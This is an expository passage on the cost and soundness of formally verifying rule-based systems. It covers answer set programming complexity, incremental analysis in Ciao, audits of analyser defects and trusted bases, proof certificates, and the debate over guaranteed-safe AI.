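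In *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) used property-based tests on a program that tracks a language model's claims. The program gives each claim a reliability score between 0 and 1, and a conclusion cannot score higher than its weakest premise. In one of their examples, an argument has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, so it scores 0.40. An average would give 0.73 and hide the weak step. The score of 0.40 is an upper limit, not the probability that the argument is right. If the scores were independent probabilities, all three steps would be correct only 32% of the time.

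Their suite has 100 properties and 16 fuzz tests, which feed the program unusual or malformed inputs. Each property and fuzz test ran on more than 100,000 generated cases. One property required every phase to be able to return to the idle state. It failed for the "operation" phase because the design had no transition from that phase to idle. Gilda and Gilda decided that this phase was meant to be final, an assumption they had never written down, and narrowed the property accordingly.

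These tests check the program that manages the claims, not the reasoning of the language model that makes them. A program that works exactly as specified would still pass an incorrect claim with a high score. Gilda and Gilda describe their evaluation with an actual model, GPT-4o, as preliminary. This distinction matters for any system that surrounds a language model with ordinary code. The agency could check the properties in the table on r1 to r5 for every combination of facts, but it could only estimate how often a chatbot would violate them.

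## Judging the cost and soundness of a verification

The agency can check r1 to r5 for every combination of facts because there are only 64. For a larger theory the same check could take years, and even a finished proof depends on assumptions and tools that may be wrong. Before the agency pays for a proof or relies on one, it needs to know what makes verification expensive and which parts of the result it is taking on trust.

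### How the rule language affects the cost

In a theory without variables, every rule is about particular statements such as "Dan is cleared". If the theory also has no negation, iteration from the empty set finds all its conclusions. Every round except the last adds at least one statement, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the theory. *Backdoors to Normality for Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2013) restates the underlying result that such a program has a single minimal model, which is the least fixpoint. Rules r1 to r5 contain negation but still take little compute, because an engine can settle "cleared" first, then "suspended" and then "pay".

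In answer set programming, conclusions may depend on each other's negation, and no such order need exist. A solver then has to search for a set of statements S that passes this test:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not p" where p is in S.
2. Drop the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Compute the least fixpoint of the rules that are left. If it equals S, then S is an answer set.

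For the even loop between Dan's suspension and his clearance, suppose S contains "under review" and "suspended". Step 1 deletes the rule that clears anyone who isn't suspended. Step 2 turns r4 into "suspended if under review", and the fixpoint equals S. Testing each candidate is fast, but n undecided statements give up to 2ⁿ candidates. *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) notes that deciding whether any answer set exists is NP-complete. Every known algorithm can therefore take exponential time in the worst case.

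Some ASP languages also allow "or" in a rule's conclusion, as in "suspended(X) or referred(X) if under_review(X)". The rules left after step 2 may then have several minimal models. To accept S, the solver must show that S satisfies these rules and that no smaller subset of S does. Checking the subsets is a second hard search inside the search for S.

| Rule language | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
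| rules without negation or variables | does a conclusion follow? | polynomial time |
| ASP without disjunction | is there an answer set? | NP-complete |
| ASP without disjunction | does a conclusion hold in every answer set? | coNP-complete |
| ASP with disjunction | is there an answer set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ASP with disjunction | does a conclusion hold in every answer set? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| unrestricted logic programs | does a conclusion follow? | undecidable |

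Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step, and Π₂ᵖ contains their complements. The last row follows from the halting problem, as the first section describes.

A particular theory may be easier to solve than the worst case in its language. *Dual-normal Logic Programs* (2015) recalls that finding an answer set is only NP-complete, even with disjunction, if no rule has more than one condition without "not" (apart from rules that merely forbid combinations). In other theories, fixing the truth of a small set of statements, called a backdoor, removes all the disjunction that makes the problem harder. According to *Backdoors to Tractable Answer-Set Programming* (2011), the extra computation due to disjunction then depends on the size of the smallest backdoor, although the remaining problem is still intractable.

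Variables also add computation, because most ASP solvers write out a copy of each rule for every combination of constants. With 1,000 claimants, a rule with three variables can become a billion rules. Rules r1 to r5 have one variable each, so they become only 5,000 in total.

The language used to state a property also matters. In a position paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Logic and Practice of Programming (LPOP)* (2020), Cousot considers arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a logic in which a program can decide every formula. But a loop can multiply by repeated addition, and stating what it computes requires multiplication, which makes the logic undecidable. A loop that multiplies repeatedly computes powers, for which the extended logic has no symbol either. Cousot prefers abstract domains partly because their operations are predictable algorithms, whereas explaining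 why an SMT solver failed "may be a titanic task".

### How the number of cases grows

The complexity classes in the table describe reasoning from one set of facts, but a verifier has to cover every possible set. Suppose the agency adds 20 exceptions to its rules, and each may or may not apply to a claimant, independently of the others. The exceptions alone give 2²⁰ combinations.

| Exceptions | Combinations | Time at one million checks per second |
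|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 36,500 years |

Twenty exceptions and the six original questions about each claimant give 67,108,864 cases, which would still take about a minute to check. With 40 or more exceptions, the agency needs a better method than enumeration.

For rules without negation, one run can sometimes replace all the others. Adding facts to such rules never removes a conclusion, so a run that assumes every possible fact derives every conclusion that any claimant's facts could produce. If a forbidden conclusion is missing from that run, this proves that no claimant can receive it. If the conclusion appears, it may be a false alarm, because the run can combine facts that never occur together.

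### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | How it saves work | What it gives up or requires |
|---|---|---|
| coarser domain | stores "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each exception, so 20 exceptions need 20 entries | loses the links between exceptions and causes more false alarms |
| modular analysis | examines one part of the theory at a time | needs clear interfaces, and the first full analysis may be slower |
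| incremental analysis | reuses earlier results after an edit | needs stored results and an exact record of the edit |
| restriction to expected queries | ignores calls that nobody should make | the proof covers no other query |
| time limit | stops and returns "unknown" | leaves the property unproved |

The coarser domain works well if each exception blocks a payment by itself, but badly if the agency records exactly one of two exceptions for everyone, because the domain does not preserve the fact that at least one must be present. A time limit is safe only if the next step treats "unknown" as a failed proof, which interwhen did not do.

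*Incrementalizing Context-sensitive Analyses for Modularized Programs* (García-Contreras, Morales and Hermenegildo, 2018) combines modular and incremental analysis for logic programs. If the agency keeps its eligibility rules in one module and its payment rules in another, the analyser stores the calls that the payment module makes to the eligibility module, together with the answers. After an edit to r1, it reanalyses the eligibility module for those calls. It stops if the answers are unchanged. Otherwise, it reanalyses the payment module with the new answers and continues until nothing changes.

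When someone adds a rule, the analyser can resume iterating from the old result, because that result lies below the new fixpoint. Deleting a rule leaves the old result safe, but it may be too coarse, so the analyser discards whatever depended on the deleted rule and recomputes it. García-Contreras and colleagues prove that, for a finite abstract domain, this incremental analysis gives the same result as a fresh one.

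This reasoning assumes rules without default negation. Deleting r4 can add payments, as shown earlier, so an incremental analyser for r1 to r5 would have to recompute the upper bound on "pay" after the deletion.

### Measured running times

García-Contreras and colleagues tested their method on 13 programs with 6 to 229 clauses (facts and rules), adding or deleting one clause at a time. *VeriFly* (2021) describes a version of Ciao's analyser that works inside a text editor and rechecks a program's assertions after each edit. Its test program, chat-80, has about 5,200 lines and answers geography questions in English.

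| Program and edit | Fresh analysis | Incremental analysis |
|---|---|---|
| `read` (94 clauses), one clause added | 394.8 ms | 4.07 ms |
| chat-80, rules and assertions edited | 18.1 s | 5.1 s |
| chat-80, only assertions edited | 18.2 s | 2.0 s |

The first row is one of the best results in its experiment. The chat-80 times are for the most precise of three domains. With the other two, a fresh analysis took about 3 seconds, so reusing results saved less. Editing only the assertions takes the least computation because the inferred facts stay the same and the tool only compares them with the new assertions.

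Dividing a program into modules can slow down the first analysis. Analyzing `cleandirs` took 416 milliseconds as a whole program and 852 with the modular method, though an older modular method took 1,277. The benefit of incremental verification also varies widely outside logic programming. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) reports speedups from 1.06 to 109.64 times. Small programs gained least because almost any change forced the tool to re-evaluate nearly everything. Strong dependencies between functions also reduced the gain.

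The choice of domain can matter more than either technique. *Checkification* (Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues, 2025) reports analysis times for many of Ciao's domains. A small program that differentiates formulas took 0.28 seconds with a groundness domain and about 40 minutes with a domain of types. Analysing the s(CASP) reasoner itself, which has 44 modules, took 10 seconds for groundness and up to 329 seconds for the slowest domain. An agency that wanted to analyse its inference engine as well as its rules could therefore expect some results within minutes.

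Engineers can also reduce the number of variables that an analysis tracks. *Abstract Environment Trimming* (2024) reports that this made the analysis of one sorting library 67 times faster with one abstract domain. For most of the other libraries it made little difference, and in one case the analysis took ten times as long.

### An audit of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verification result to be valid. Before accepting a proof, the agency can review each part of this base.

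| Part | How a failure shows | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics of the rule language | the engine and the analyser draw different conclusions from the same facts | a written definition of "not" and of rule order, and test cases that both programs have run |
| Theory | the system follows its rules and still contradicts the guidance | a review by someone who knows the policy, and tests with answers taken from it |
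| Property | an obviously bad rule base passes, such as one that pays nobody | a full list of bans and duties, and failed proofs for deliberately broken rules |
| Translation | officials disagree with the formula about a particular claimant | cases on which the possible readings differ, with an official's decision on each |
| Input assumptions | real records fall outside the declared ranges, such as an income of −200 | run-time checks on the ranges, and a count of the records they reject |
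| Tools outside the model | a database or neural network returns something that the proof ruled out | a list of every outside tool and what the proof assumes about it |
| Analyser code | a run violates a property that the analyser reported as proved | tests of the analyser, or a certificate that a separate program has checked |
| Changes since the proof | the deployed rules, engine or models differ from the analysed versions | version numbers for every part, and a new analysis after each change |

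Some of these failures stay hidden for a long time. A wrong verdict from the analyser may show up the first time a run contradicts it. Runs don't expose a property that is too weak, so the agency has to look for the weakness deliberately. One way is to delete "not suspended" from r3 and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, either the property doesn't mean what the agency thinks or the analyser is faulty.

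Programmers can also introduce assumptions through the analyser's own interface. In Ciao, a programmer can mark an assertion as "trust", and the analyser then accepts it without proof. In an example from Ferreiro and colleagues, such an assertion stated that raising an integer to an integer power gives an integer. The program returned a floating-point number, so the analyser reasoned correctly from a false assertion and reached a wrong conclusion. An auditor should ask for a list of all trusted assertions, just as a reviewer of a Lean proof asks for its axioms.

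The same list should include settings. Ferreiro and colleagues note that almost all current abstract interpretation systems rely on run-time checks staying enabled, while Ciao's analyser does so only if the user selects that option.

The last row of the table is especially hard to satisfy when an outside company supplies the language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that such a model may change without the system owner's control or knowledge. The agency can keep the version it tested only if the supplier allows it. The agency could at least run a set of known letters through the model every day and stop relying on it when the results change.

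### How errors in analysers come to light

Ciao's analyser has more than half a million lines of code. Other researchers have worked on verifying its central algorithm, PLAI, with the proof assistant Isabelle, but Ferreiro and colleagues say that verifying the actual implementation remains a challenge. They therefore test it, using the program's own run-time checks:

1. The analyser examines a program and writes its findings into the source code as assertions with the status "true".
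2. The method changes each status to "check", which turns the findings into run-time tests.
3. Ciao generates random inputs that satisfy the preconditions and runs the program on them.

The findings are supposed to hold in every run, so a failed test means the analyser inferred something false or the test is wrong. For large applications, Ferreiro and colleagues used the modified program normally. The experiments found 21 defects, 4 of them already known.

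| Location of the defect | Number |
|---|---|
| implementation of an abstract domain | 10 |
| fixpoint algorithm | 1 |
| components that gave the same property different meanings | 3 |
| run-time tests | 5 |
| libraries and outside tools | 2 |

One of the domain defects concerned the predicate that computes the length of a list. Someone had accidentally deleted the line describing calls in which the length is still unknown. As a result, the analyser treated these calls as always failing and the code after them as unreachable. This error is dangerous because any property holds for code that never runs. If the agency's payment step came after such a call, the analyser could "prove" that the agency never pays a suspended claimant.

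Ferreiro and colleagues found no defects in the most mature domains and many in the experimental ones. This is a reason to prefer well-used domains, but even those depend on other code. A fault in a library caused one type domain that they class as mature to give a wrong result. The length error and the fixpoint error both appeared when programmers reorganised working code, so a clean test report applies only to the version of the analyser that was tested.

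The tests usually took about a minute or less per program. They can't show that the analyser is sound, because they cover only the sample programs and inputs. They also miss errors that make a finding too vague, such as reporting "any value" instead of "a whole number", because the vague finding is still true.

Differential testing can find both soundness and precision errors. It runs several analysers on the same programs and looks for conflicting results, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) found soundness or precision issues in four of six analysers this way. However, the method misses mistakes that all the analysers share.

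### Certificates that a separate program can check

The agency doesn't have to trust as much of the analyser if the analyser must supply evidence for its result. In abstraction-carrying code, the supplier of a program sends a certificate with it, which is the fixpoint that the analysis found. According to *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code*, the recipient runs a checker that tests whether the certificate is a fixpoint of the abstract rules and whether it lies within the safety policy.

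For the hardship balance, the certificate would be "a multiple of 100 between 0 and 1,000". The checker can confirm it with a single abstract step, as in the earlier example of a language model's guess, without widening, narrowing or repeated rounds. *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010) shows that the supplier can often omit large parts of the certificate because the checker can reconstruct them during its single pass.

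A certificate leaves part of the analyser in the trusted base, because the checker still needs a correct abstract version of each operation. If the checker used the same domain code as Ciao's analyser, it would probably repeat most of the ten domain errors in the table. For instance, if the line for list lengths were missing, the checker would also treat the code after the call as unreachable and accept the certificate. A checker with its own fixpoint code should catch the one error in the fixpoint algorithm.

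The recipient can get more assurance from a certificate by using a checker with independently written domain operations, or by proving those operations correct, as ProveSound does for neural networks. This takes much less work than verifying half a million lines of analyser code. The recipient also has to make sure that the certificate applies to the rules actually in use and that the check uses the intended policy.

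### Analysers that are unsound on purpose

Some analysers miss errors because their developers decided to ignore certain behaviour. A tool might skip rules that another program adds at run time, or follow a recursive rule for only ten steps. Covering such behaviour safely could take too long, or make the tool warn about almost every rule. Leaving it out gives the user fewer warnings, and a larger share of them are likely to be real.

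An unsound tool can be useful during development. If it reports that the agency pays a suspended claimant and gives an example, an official can run that example through the real system. If the system makes the payment, the violation is real, regardless of what the tool left out. The agency can also run a fast unsound tool after every edit and a slower sound one before each release.

The absence of warnings is weaker evidence. It means only that the tool found nothing in the behaviour it examined, so it can't justify removing a run-time check or skipping a review. The agency may be able to recover a guarantee, but only if the developers state exactly what they left out. For example, an analysis that ignores rules added at run time can be sound for a system that never adds any, but the agency then has to enforce that condition and list it among the assumptions in its audit.

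### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

The agency's proofs concern a small set of rules, but some researchers want proofs about how powerful AI systems affect the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

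Proponents of formal verification argue largely from the limits of testing. A test suite covers a tiny share of the situations a capable system could face, and the system might behave differently during a test. A proof certificate covers every situation in the model. People can also check it without trusting its author, so an untrusted AI system could write it.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, which describe the physical world only approximately. He argues that the most serious threats involve processes too complex to model accurately enough, and that nobody can make the measurements of starting conditions that a proof would also need. He doubts that progress in AI will fill these gaps soon enough. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list of known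 pathogens, but proving that no accepted sequence can hurt anyone would require a model of what arbitrary sequences do in a human body.

Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that can happen, as in abstract interpretation. This answers the demand for precision, but someone still has to show that the model leaves nothing out, which can't be proved within the model itself. A model broad enough to be safe may also include so many impossible disasters that the verifier rejects every useful system.

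Supporters' other main reply is that critical software and hardware will need proofs as AI systems get better at finding inputs that break them. Test results can bound the error rate if the system's later use resembles the tests, but an attacker looks for the rare input that the tests missed. This is a strong argument for formally verifying digital barriers, such as the software that decides whether a payment leaves the agency, but it does not extend to everything around them. A proof that the agency never pays an uncleared claimant doesn't establish that a clearance letter is genuine. Even chip designers, who can ignore most of the physics by working with ones and zeros, formally verify only parts of their designs.

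The safety specification is another obstacle. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. Language models have since made such translations much easier to produce, but the results on Virginia driving law showed that they are not reliable. Fisher and colleagues add that a regulator may need to know both what a system did and why. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit needs a different remedy from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

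Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on guaranteed safety in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The proofs in the 2026 research on AI agents are much narrower than the programme's long-term aim. In interwhen, for example, Lean proofs show that a verifier matches a written policy. Alglave and Cousot's safeguard keeps actions within an application's policy if the event records are accurate. Neither result predicts an AI system's physical effects.

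Lee and colleagues give formal methods a more limited role, as one of seven kinds of evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The other kinds include test results, expert judgement and data from operation. They argue that AI systems need a mix of evidence because developers discover many of the systems' capabilities only after training, and often have no agreed right answers to test against.

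In a safety case for the agency, a proof could support the claim that the corrected rules never pay an uncleared claimant. Test results would support the claim that the network reads clearance letters accurately, and audits of past cases would support the claim that officials issue those letters properly. If the supplier updated the network, the agency would have to repeat the tests, but the proof about the rules would still hold.
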